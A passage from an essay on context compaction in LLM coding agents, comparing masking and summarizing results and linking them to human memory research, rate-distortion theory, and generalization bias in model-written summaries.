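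Chroma knew the question when it chose what to keep in the 300-token versions, so they show the most that shortening could achieve. A summarizer has no such information about what the agent will need next, so its task is like estimating need from prior odds without a cue.

Chroma does not explain why performance falls. According to The Decoder, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind has said that a model must divide its attention across everything in its input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text without changing its length.

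More recent results suggest that length alone does less damage to coding agents, at least up to 128,000 tokens. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models in one harness with context windows of different sizes. The test problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. When the harness shortened the history, the agents' solve rate was 35.7 percentage points higher than when it kept all of it in a 32,000-token window, but only 2.7 points higher in a 128,000-token window. Over the same range, the share of full-history runs that failed because they overflowed the window fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the agents finish. If the extra text had been confusing them badly, shortening it should still have helped a lot in the larger windows.

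### Deleting compared with summarizing

The simplest way to shorten a history is to delete old tool results. Anthropic offers a feature that replaces them with placeholders once the context passes a threshold, and has reported a 29% gain from it on an internal test. It's unclear from that figure how much of the gain came from avoiding overflow, or whether a summary would have done as well.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *The Complexity Trap*. Masking replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Summarization condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, with the average cost per problem in brackets.

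| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

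Each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so most of the differences in solve rate mean little. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, whose solve rate fell significantly with both methods, and more with summarizing than with masking. The savings are large and fairly consistent.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with its full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would prompt an agent to give up. This is plausible but not established, and masking also lengthened runs for Qwen3-32B, by 13%.

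Fan and colleagues also tested deletion and summarizing separately, so their results give an estimate of what rewriting adds. On average across their four models and four window sizes, agents solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench problems with no shortening, 49.0% with deletion alone and 49.6% with summarizing alone. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 23.3%, 29.5% and 30.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from shortening the context. Summarizing had a clearer advantage in some cases, notably for the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, in the smallest window. There, the model solved 58.4% of the SWE-bench problems with summaries and 51.4% with deletion, at about half the cost.

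Coding is a favourable case for deleting tool results. They made up around 84% of an average turn in preliminary tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues, and an agent can usually reopen a file if it needs to. Masking keeps the agent's own messages, which often already record what it learned from a result. Deletion may do worse where tool results are short.

Even in coding, the right amount to delete depends on the harness. A ten-turn window worked well in SWE-agent, the harness used for the main experiments, but performance dropped sharply in OpenHands, where the researchers had to widen the window to 58 turns to match summarizing.

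Masking also only slows the growth of the context, because the agent's own messages keep accumulating. In *ReFold*'s (2026) tests, methods that removed only tool results exceeded a fixed budget at rates of 38% to 86%. Compacting the agent's messages as well reduced the rate to zero. A long enough session therefore needs more than masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues tried masking first and summarizing only after 43 turns. On a sample of 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

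### Choosing what to delete

Masking by age is a crude version of the recency rule. It can delete a result the agent still needs while keeping the contents of a file that the agent has since changed. *Contexture* (2026) describes a system that instead removes material that later operations have superseded, while the harness keeps the full record. This approach is close to Richards and Frankland's point about outdated information.

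Other systems let the agent decide what to forget. In *CTXAgent* (2026), the agent replaces each tool result with a one-line note once it has finished with it, and its instructions require it to preserve what the user has said. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, tested a similar design that archives each original so the agent can retrieve it. In a debugging session followed by an unrelated task, the agent replaced 26 results totalling more than two million characters with notes totalling under 10,000. Its final prompt was 75% smaller than that of an agent with its full history, and the session cost roughly 70% less, though it took 17% longer. Both agents passed the main test, even though the full-history agent's context exceeded 800,000 tokens. But each agent ran only one session. The method saved nothing in a second comparison, and in an earlier one the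 agent using it scored 4 out of 12, while the agent with its full history scored 6.

Agents seldom restore deleted text when they can, although the option should make forgetting much safer. The agent in Franke's debugging session never reopened an archived result. Fan and colleagues found that agents never used recall in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, and that offering it did not improve accuracy over plain deletion. The tasks may not have required the missing text. The agents may also have failed to detect that anything was missing, since a placeholder or a short note is a poor cue.

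In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) choose what to delete from an agent's context based on what the agent could recover from elsewhere. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action. When the context exceeds its budget, the harness removes old actions first, because their effects are already saved in the files. It keeps an exploration until it has removed every action that depended on it, and it never removes the user's messages. In terms of Anderson's rule, the gain from keeping something is small if the agent can easily find it again.

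Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session of about 80 million tokens, with at most 80,000 in the context at once. It solved 68.25% of them, against 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. This shows that material left over from earlier tasks did no measurable harm. It is weaker evidence about what the agent remembered, because the tasks were independent. When they reduced the context limit to about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up but tasks took up to twice as long, as the agent went back over code it had already explored.

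A small case study on the Linux kernel used tasks that did build on each other. The agent first added a new system call, which lets programs request something from the kernel, and then had to make the call's output available elsewhere. With ordinary compaction, the summary described what the call did but left out the structural details needed to connect to it, so the agent had to explore the code again. With structured eviction, the agent still had those details and finished the second task without exploring the code again. Two tasks later, it got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed a person's help.

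## Rate-distortion theory and the choice of loss function

Schacter's defence of memory errors mostly assumes that no other design could keep the benefits with fewer errors. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1950s, makes such assumptions testable because it gives the lowest error that any memory of a given size can achieve. That minimum depends on how one counts errors, and this choice can determine whether an agent's summary keeps a rarely needed rule.

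### Rate and distortion

A source produces data *X*, such as a series of coin flips or an agent's history. An encoder turns *X* into a shorter code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction, *X̂*.

The rate is the amount of information that the reconstruction carries about the original. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, define it as mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the original once one has the reconstruction:

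*I*(*X*; *X̂*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *X̂*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy, or the uncertainty about the original before seeing the reconstruction, and *H*(*X* | *X̂*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

A distortion measure, *d*(*x*, *x̂*), gives the cost of reconstructing *x* as *x̂*. It is also called a loss function. In Marzen and DeDeo's example, an animal must not mistake a tiger for a bush, but it can safely use one representation for tigers and lions. The rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) is the least mutual information that keeps the expected distortion at or below *D*:

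*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *X̂*), subject to E[*d*(*X*, *X̂*)] ≤ *D*

The minimum is over every possible way of producing the reconstruction. No code can go below this rate, but codes that encode long sequences as a whole can get arbitrarily close to it.

For a fair coin, let each wrong flip cost 1, so that *D* is the share of flips the reconstruction gets wrong. Someone who has the reconstruction is uncertain only about whether a given flip is one of the wrong ones. That uncertainty is at most *H*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The reconstruction must therefore remove at least 1 − *H*(*D*) of the original one bit. A reconstruction with random errors at rate *D* removes exactly that much, so for *D* up to one half

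*R*(*D*) = 1 − *H*(*D*)

At *D* = 0.11, *H*(*D*) is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, so *R*(*D*) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Tolerating errors in 11% of the bits therefore halves the storage. Storing every other flip and guessing the rest would take the same space but get 25% of the flips wrong on average.

A small code shows where the advantage comes from. For every three flips, it stores only whether most were heads or tails and reconstructs all three as the majority, so heads-heads-tails comes back as heads-heads-heads. It uses one bit per three flips and gets 25% of the flips wrong, compared with 33% for storing one flip and guessing the other two. Longer codes with the same rate could reduce the errors to about 17%.

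The false head resembles the missing word in a DRM list, because the code keeps the general character of the sequence and the decoder fills in a typical example. But the majority code is the best use of one bit only if the decoder has to give an answer for every flip. If the decoder can leave blanks, with a loss of 0.2 for a blank and 1 for a wrong flip, then storing one flip exactly and leaving the other two blank gives an average loss of 0.13 per flip, compared with 0.25 for the majority code. A limited number of bits makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss function determines whether the best memory contains anything false.

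### Human memory on a fixed budget

*Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) applies the theory to visual working memory and to tasks in which people sort stimuli into categories. *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, also by Sims, uses it to explain generalization. For example, a bird that has eaten one poisonous butterfly avoids others that look like it, and this tendency falls off exponentially as the resemblance weakens. Sims derives this exponential decline from efficient coding.

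Bates and Jacobs (2020) argue in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory* that an efficient memory gives short codes to common items, as Morse code does with common letters, and uses more bits for whatever matters to the task. In an experiment they cite, people viewed plant-like objects with leaves of different widths, and gave more correct answers when the widths clustered around an average than when they were spread evenly. Clustered widths are easier to compress, so this result would be expected if people adapt their codes to what they usually see.

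Rate-distortion theory does not specify which errors matter, and standard compression makes errors that look nothing like human ones. For example, a heavily compressed JPEG image breaks up into blocks. In *Optimal forgetting*, Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) propose that people compress experiences using their general knowledge of the world, which they call semantic compression. Under this proposal, general knowledge also determines the distortion measure, so losing a detail adds little distortion if it doesn't change how a person interprets the event.

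Nagy and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks that compress data into a limited set of internal variables and then reconstruct it. A network trained on Wikipedia excerpts reproduced DRM lists, which contain words related to a missing theme word, better than it reproduced random words. But it also produced the missing word about as often as the words on the list. Stronger compression makes such a network's output more typical of the topic, and human recall changes in a similar way over time. In a study they cite, recall of the listed words fell sharply over three weeks, while recall of the missing words hardly changed.

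A second network learned chess positions. Training on more games made it better at reconstructing positions from real games, but helped much less when the pieces were shuffled. Human experts show the same pattern.

This strengthens Schacter's case because it shows that gist-like errors follow from making the best use of a fixed capacity. It does not show that human memory has that capacity or minimizes that loss function. The errors also depend on what the network has learned. In the Wikipedia network, *chair* was strongly related to *organization*, presumably because the head of an organization is often called its chair, so the network would poorly predict what people falsely recall after hearing *table* and *sofa*. A summarizer that fills gaps will likewise fill them with whatever was typical in its training data.

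Compression can also help people tell similar things apart. In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments in which people studied pictures of everyday objects and later tried to distinguish them from similar ones. They used neural networks to estimate how much a lossy code would distort each pair. People did better on pairs with higher estimated distortion, perhaps because such a code discards what the two pictures have in common. But they made more false identifications on pictures that the networks compressed most aggressively. Most of these measurements describe how networks encode the pictures, so they are indirect evidence about what people store.

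The theory makes at least one wrong prediction about people. If general knowledge determines what to keep, memory should treat surprising details as noise and discard them first, yet people tend to remember surprising events well. Nagy, Orbán and Wu, in *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*, explain why with the example of someone learning to use a stovetop coffee pot. After many good cups, one tastes terrible because the water was too cold at the start. The person never thought water temperature mattered, so they don't remember it from earlier attempts. The researchers suggest that episodic memory keeps surprising events in a fairly raw form to avoid this problem.

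An agent runs the same risk when debugging. A summary optimal for its current theory, such as the time-zone bug in the online shop, may discard the evidence that the theory is wrong.

### A rule that is rarely needed

Suppose a history contains ten items and the summary has room for four. Nine of the items are facts about the task. The agent will need each fact with probability 0.3, and if a needed fact is missing, the loss is 1, perhaps a few minutes of repeated work. The tenth item is a rule against changing the live database. The agent will need the rule with probability only 0.02, but if it is missing then, the loss is 100.

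Suppose a summary is scored by the number of items that the agent needs but doesn't have. Omitting a fact then adds 0.3 to the expected score and omitting the rule adds only 0.02, so the rule is the first to drop. If the score is the expected loss instead, omitting a fact still adds 0.3, but omitting the rule adds 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the rule is the first to keep.

| The summary keeps | Expected number of needed items missing | Expected cost | Cost if the agent needs all ten |
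|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 1.52 | 3.5 | 105 |
| Three facts and the rule | 1.80 | 1.8 | 6 |

Each summary is optimal under one of the two scores. The rule is worth including if the loss from breaking it is more than 0.3/0.02 = 15 times the loss from lacking a fact.

A developer who tested both summaries over 20 sessions would probably choose the wrong one. There is about a 67% chance that the agent would never need the rule in those sessions, and the summary that drops it would then look better because it contains one more useful fact.

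The last column of the table gives the worst case, which ignores probability. If the agent needed the rule only once in a thousand sessions, the expected loss from omitting it would be 0.1, so minimizing average loss would mean dropping the rule, while minimizing the worst case would still mean keeping it. Worst-case scoring suits rules that protect against irreversible damage, but it gives poor guidance when the summary can't hold them all. If omitting any one of five rules would cause the same loss and there is room for only four, the worst case is the same whichever rule is dropped.

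### How short a summary can be

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ask how long a summary must be for an agent to answer later questions from it. This is difficult because the summarizer must choose what to keep before it sees the question. Summarizing the full history again for every question would avoid this problem but would be slow and expensive. They estimate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes at least 26 minutes.

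Their main theorem connects compaction to a standard problem in computer science. Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question that Alice has not seen and must answer it from the message alone. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a given level. If Alice is the summarizer and Bob is the model that continues the work, the shortest adequate summary has exactly this length. The proof is short because the two problems are the same except for their names, so known limits on Alice's message apply to every possible summarizer.

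For example, an agent might record which outside software packages a project uses, and the user might later ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could contain any package, so a summary that always gives the right answer must in effect contain every package the project uses. Better summarizing cannot remove this requirement, but the agent can keep the project's full package list in a file outside the summary.

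The theorem covers both ways of scoring in the worked case. The average version assumes that histories and questions come from a known distribution. In the worst-case version, an adversary picks the history and the question without seeing the summary. The worst-case version needs a summary at least as long as the average version does, and often longer.

Tirmazi and colleagues also compare writing new text with only selecting items to keep, as masking does. Suppose a history can contain any number of 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name. A method that only selects has to copy the names of the items that occurred, so it may need 10,240 bits to record exactly which ones did. A method that writes new text can record a yes or no for each possible item in a fixed order, which takes only 1,024 bits. In general, for *n* possible items, selection can take log₂ *n* times as much space. The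 shorter record works only if the reader has the same ordered list.

Real summaries can fall well short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation and ran Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They explained in the prompt that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address had been in the set. Over three runs, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong from the summaries, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it got 2% wrong.

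The summaries described the kinds of addresses in the set, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about hockey in Montreal. This gist was useless for the task. A Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item belongs to a set, would have got about a third of the answers wrong in the same space. The theorem concerns how much information a summary needs, not how hard it is to compute, so a language model might still be unable to build or read a Bloom filter reliably without a tool. Thousands of arbitrary strings are also about the hardest material to summarise in prose.

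### Longer histories and summaries of similar length

Those summaries were only about 1,800 characters long, although the prompt set no limit. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found that models tend to write summaries of similar length however much they have to summarize. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on question-answering documents and long conversations.

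| Tokens in the history | Average tokens in the summary | Summary as a share of the history |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 15.8% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The history grew 48-fold, but the summary grew only about threefold. The rate per token of history therefore falls as a session gets longer, so distortion should rise unless the extra material is repetitive. An agent that waits longer before compacting has its history compressed more heavily. Cim and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that models learned a typical summary length from their training data.

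They also conclude that prompts hardly affect summary length, but their own figures show a fivefold difference in one case. Given 96,000 tokens of question-answering documents, gpt-oss-120B produced summaries that were 0.79% of the input's length when asked for a concise summary and 4.16% when asked for a very detailed one, though even the detailed summaries were short.

Summary length also varied between runs. When each model summarized the same 96,000 tokens ten times, the standard deviation of the length was between 43% and 172% of the mean, so a fact could appear in one summary and be missing from the next.

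Dividing the history into blocks and summarizing each one gives more control. With blocks of 2,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120B kept between 27% and 51% of the input, depending on the prompt and the material. Smaller blocks also made answers based on the summaries more accurate. But this method distributes the extra space evenly across the history, and a longer summary brings back some of the problems that compaction is meant to solve.

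### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Many tests of summaries compare them with the original text and treat every fact as equally important. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, argue that this is the wrong loss for an agent, since a fact matters only if the agent later uses it. Their system lets the agent keep working from its full history while the summarizer runs. A judge, by default the agent's own model with a separate prompt, then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used while the summarizer ran and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

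In one example, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere, and the tests failed. In another, the agent was checking three candidate answers, and the correct one was missing from the summary. About 90% of the failures were omissions like this one.

Slipstream raised the share of tasks solved by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction, across two models, two sets of tasks and several compaction thresholds. On coding tasks with the smaller model, running the summarizer in the background without a judge brought almost no improvement, so the gain there came from the judge's checks.

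However, the judge has access to only a few future steps. The agent completed an average of 2.1 steps during compaction on web-browsing tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks. Chen and colleagues defend this short window with evidence that 88% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour on the coding tasks first appeared within three steps.

This works well for facts the agent needs soon and often. But the agent is unlikely to need the database rule in the next three steps, so the judge would usually accept a summary without it. Slipstream's loss is based on near-term use instead of treating all facts alike, but it still gives no extra weight to a rare disaster.

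### Who sets the loss

Evolution sets an animal's loss function, because an animal that mistakes a tiger for a bush suffers the consequences itself. When a summary leaves out the database rule, the user suffers them, and the people who decide what the summarizer should keep may never learn of the omission.

A harness developer sets part of the loss by writing the prompt. Pi's prompt has a section for the user's constraints, which in effect reserves space for rules that the agent seldom needs. But the summarizer may be unable to minimize a loss even when the prompt states it. Tirmazi and colleagues told the model exactly which errors to avoid, and it still produced an unhelpful description of the set.

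Training can also set the loss, if developers reward a summarizer for how well the agent does afterwards. A reward that counts only completed tasks gives the database rule no weight unless breaking it makes a task fail, and the agent might finish more tasks without the rule.

Usually only the user knows that breaking the rule would mean a loss of 100 rather than 1. If the user puts the rule in `AGENTS.md`, the summary no longer needs to include it. In the worked case, the summary could then keep four facts, and the expected loss would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. This only helps with rules that the user recognizes as important and writes down in advance. "You can edit `retry.py` but no other billing file" is the kind of instruction people give halfway through a session, in an ordinary message that the summarizer will later shorten.

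## How memories of episodes turn into general knowledge

Schacter defends memory errors partly because the processes that produce them also let people generalize. Generalizing takes more than losing detail. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, use birthday parties to distinguish gist from schema. The gist of one party is a short account of what happened there, such as Sam bringing out the cake. A schema is what usually happens at birthday parties, and it draws on many of them. Compaction produces something like the gist of a session, but it is less clear that it produces anything like a schema.

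### Fast and slow learning

James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the brain needs two learning systems because one system could not do well at both learning general knowledge and remembering single events. If a neural network learns that birds fly and then trains only on penguins, it may start to treat robins as flightless, because the new examples change the same weights that held the old knowledge. The network can avoid this problem, called catastrophic interference, by changing its weights slowly and mixing the penguins with other birds, but an animal that learned everything this slowly would not remember where it saw a predator yesterday.

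Under the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly records single events, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what events have in common. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, replay connects the two. The hippocampus reactivates stored events, partly during sleep, and the neocortex learns from a mixture of them.

The division of labour is probably less neat than this. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews a model in which one pathway through the hippocampus keeps episodes apart and another picks up regularities across them.

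### Whether the detailed memory survives

On the standard view of consolidation, replay strengthens connections within the cortex until a memory no longer needs the hippocampus, and the memory keeps its details. Winocur and Moscovitch's trace transformation theory holds instead that the cortical version is a different memory, with the general meaning but few of the details. The details still depend on the hippocampus, however old the memory is. Both versions can coexist, and the one a person uses depends partly on the task.

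The theories make different predictions about hippocampal damage. If old memories have moved to the cortex, patients should lose mainly recent ones. Moscovitch and Gilboa report that patients tend to lose the details of old events too, but keep most of their general knowledge. *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories* reports such losses after damage to one small part of the hippocampus. But *Remote Memory in Epilepsy* describes hippocampal damage harming recent memories more than old ones across species, and Larry Squire and colleagues still defend the standard view. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers score memories. A patient could use general knowledge of parties to tell a convincing story about a childhood party, and a test that gave little weight to specific details would count it as a preserved memory.

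An experiment with rats suggests that the detailed version of a memory can survive even when it seems to be gone. Winocur and colleagues tested a memory that no longer depended on the hippocampus and was no longer specific to the place where the rats had learned it. After the rats returned to that place, the memory became specific and dependent on the hippocampus again. However, the rats may have relearned some of the details during the return visit.

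Evidence from delayed recall is more mixed. Sekeres and colleagues (2016) found that, over a week, people forgot the peripheral details of film clips faster than the story. According to *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, this difference disappeared when people recalled the same clips repeatedly, because the practice preserved the details. *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting* cites other studies, especially ones with pictures of objects, in which gist and detail faded at similar rates.

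On balance, the evidence suggests that a detailed memory persists alongside the schematic one, at least for a while. People forget details, but this doesn't mean that the schematic memory has replaced the detailed one.

### A network that learns from replayed memories

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer model of how replay could produce both general knowledge and distorted memories. The basic version works in four steps:

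1. **Storage.** A network standing for the hippocampus stores 10,000 images after seeing each one once. It can retrieve a whole image from part of it.
2. **Replay.** Random noise fed into this network makes it reproduce stored images.
3. **Training.** A second network, standing for the cortex, learns from the replayed images. It compresses each into a few numbers, called latent variables, and tries to rebuild the image from them. Its weights change to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the replayed one.
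4. **Recall.** Given part of an image, the trained network works out the latent variables and generates the rest.

The latent variables come to represent general features of the images, such as an object's shape and colour. Spens and Burgess could change these features separately, or combine values from different images to produce scenes the network had never seen. This is a simple form of the recombination that Schacter thinks people use to imagine the future.

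The same network also distorts what it recalls. When Spens and Burgess trained it on handwritten digits, its versions of two different 4s were more alike than the originals. It reconstructed unusually close or distant views of an object as more typical ones, as people sometimes do. A version trained on simple stories often added the missing word to DRM lists, more often when the lists were longer.

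In an extended version of the model, the hippocampus stores the general concept of a scene plus whatever the cortical network failed to predict. Someone who meets an unfamiliar animal in a forest would store "forest" in outline and the animal in detail. Spens and Burgess could adjust how surprising a detail had to be before the model stored it. A higher threshold saved space but made the recalled scenes more typical and less accurate. Spens and Burgess suggest that the hippocampus can drop a detail once the cortex predicts it well enough, though they did not simulate this.

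The model supports Schacter's claim that some errors are by-products, because the same network produces both the generalizations and the distortions. But it learned from thousands of examples with a common structure, so its success doesn't show what would happen with a handful of unrelated ones.

### When more replay makes generalization worse

*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) studies that problem with three simple networks. The "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples from a fixed rule plus random noise. The "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores each example immediately. The "student" stands for the cortex and learns from the examples that the notebook replays.

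In the main simulations, the notebook stored 100 examples. When the teacher was noiseless, more replay made the student better at recalling old examples and predicting new ones. With moderate noise, the student's predictions first improved and then got worse, because the student overfit to the noise in the stored examples. With a very noisy teacher, almost any replay made predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain should stop transferring a memory to the cortex when further transfer would harm generalization. The notebook can still recall the original examples.

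A smaller case, with one quantity to learn, shows why the best stopping point depends on noise. Let the true value vary around zero with variance *S*, and let the student have one observation of it, with added noise of variance *N*. The student starts at zero, and replay moves its estimate a fraction *k* of the way towards the observation. Its expected squared error is

(1 − *k*)²*S* + *k*²*N*

The first term is the error from learning too little, and the second is the error from learning noise. The sum is smallest when *k* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). The table sets *S* to 1 and uses the three signal-to-noise ratios, *S*/*N*, from the simulations.

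| Signal-to-noise ratio | Best fraction to transfer | Error with no transfer | Error at the best fraction | Error with full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no noise) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 20 |

Averaging helps here, as it did with the bus trips. At the lowest ratio, 100 independent observations raise the best fraction to transfer from 5% to 83%. A student should therefore generalize very little from one noisy episode but can safely generalize from a hundred.

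Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her cortex should learn that birds fly and strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt matches the strawberries. She may still remember the shirt as part of that day. A fact can be arbitrary and still be predictable, such as Paris being the capital of France. It will be just as true tomorrow, so the cortex should learn it exactly.

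The theory could also explain why studies of amnesia have produced conflicting results. Memories of predictable experiences would move to the cortex and survive hippocampal damage, while memories of unpredictable ones would still depend on the hippocampus. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of the experiences in those studies, so this explanation is easy to fit to the results after the fact. The brain would also need a way to estimate predictability. If it used only frequency, it would learn a common falsehood better than good advice that is rare.

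Together, the two models show that abstraction helps only when the episodes share some structure, there are enough of them to separate that structure from chance details, and the future resembles them. Sun and colleagues build the last condition into their model by using the same teacher to generate both the student's examples and its test cases.

### Shortening one session or generalizing from it

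A summary made during compaction usually covers a single task. The rest of the task will probably resemble what came before, but much of what the agent needs to remember happened only once. Like the fact about Paris, the user's permission to edit `retry.py` in the online-shop session is arbitrary and reliable, and it gives no information about other files. Summarizing it as "User approved edits to billing code" generalizes from one case, which is the kind of learning to avoid according to Sun and colleagues' model.

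Some sessions do contain enough repetition to generalize from. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who corrects the date format three times, from which an agent could conclude that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The shop agent's 40 trials of locking likewise support a general statement about how often locking freezes the program. But summarizing a session mostly shortens it. Drawing lessons across many runs is a separate process with its own problems. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that language models often group runs that have little in common.

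Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, model human memory using a language model to represent the cortex. The language model compresses a story into a gist code, with or without a few surprising phrases, and later expands this into a full story. In a separate step, they train the language model on its own reconstructions.

Distortions appear at the first step. In one story, Jane oversleeps on her first day at work and arrives an hour late. The version rebuilt from the gist code alone adds that she got lost looking for the office. Training then distorts the story further, since the model learns from an account that is already inaccurate. But training also gives the network new general knowledge. In other simulations, networks trained on many sequences could work out spatial and family relationships they had not seen.

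Compaction resembles the first step but lacks the second, because the summarizer's weights don't change and it gains no new general knowledge from the session. Any new generalization has to be written into the summary, and the session has to contain enough evidence for it. The usual benefit of compaction is therefore the space it saves, which is a weaker defence of its errors than the one Schacter gives for people.

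### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can be less specific than its source without generalizing. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) includes a news summary in which "more than 200 people" became "a large crowd", which is vaguer but still describes the same event. A summary generalizes when it extends a statement to new cases, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general.

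Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models do this. They collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in total. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Only 20% of the original medical abstracts contained such a conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that contained one for four of the models.

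| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalize more. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was much more effective. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

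People can summarize research without making this mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles. This comparison included GPT models and DeepSeek but not Claude, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

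These results count changes in wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, so some of them may have been true. The models are also old, and summarizing a paper differs from summarizing an agent's work. Still, a coding agent could easily make the same change when summarizing its work, turning "the checkout tests passed" into "the tests pass".

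A later experiment suggests one reason. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people rate research conclusions, and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some conclusions were generics, unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Others were in the past tense or hedged with words such as "might". Laypeople rated the generics as more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. If models treat broad wording as a sign of a strong finding, they may be more likely to use it in summaries. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't confirm this.

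Developers can prompt a summarizer to shorten and generalize separately. The prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) has the model describe its work in less detail at each compaction, first dropping steps and then merging outcomes. It also has the model extract knowledge worth keeping and carry it forward in full, which would prevent useful facts from losing detail with each summary. But the model doesn't reconsider whether old knowledge is worth keeping, although later statements can revise it. If it wrongly recorded that the user had approved edits to billing code, the mistake would survive every later compaction unless something in the session contradicted it.

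## Whether false memories help reasoning and whether generalizing requires them

Puzzles whose answer is the word missing from a DRM list can test claim B, that the false content is itself useful. Studies of how people connect separate events provide evidence about claim A, that errors are by-products of a useful process, and about whether people could get the benefit without the error.

### Puzzles whose answer is the missing word

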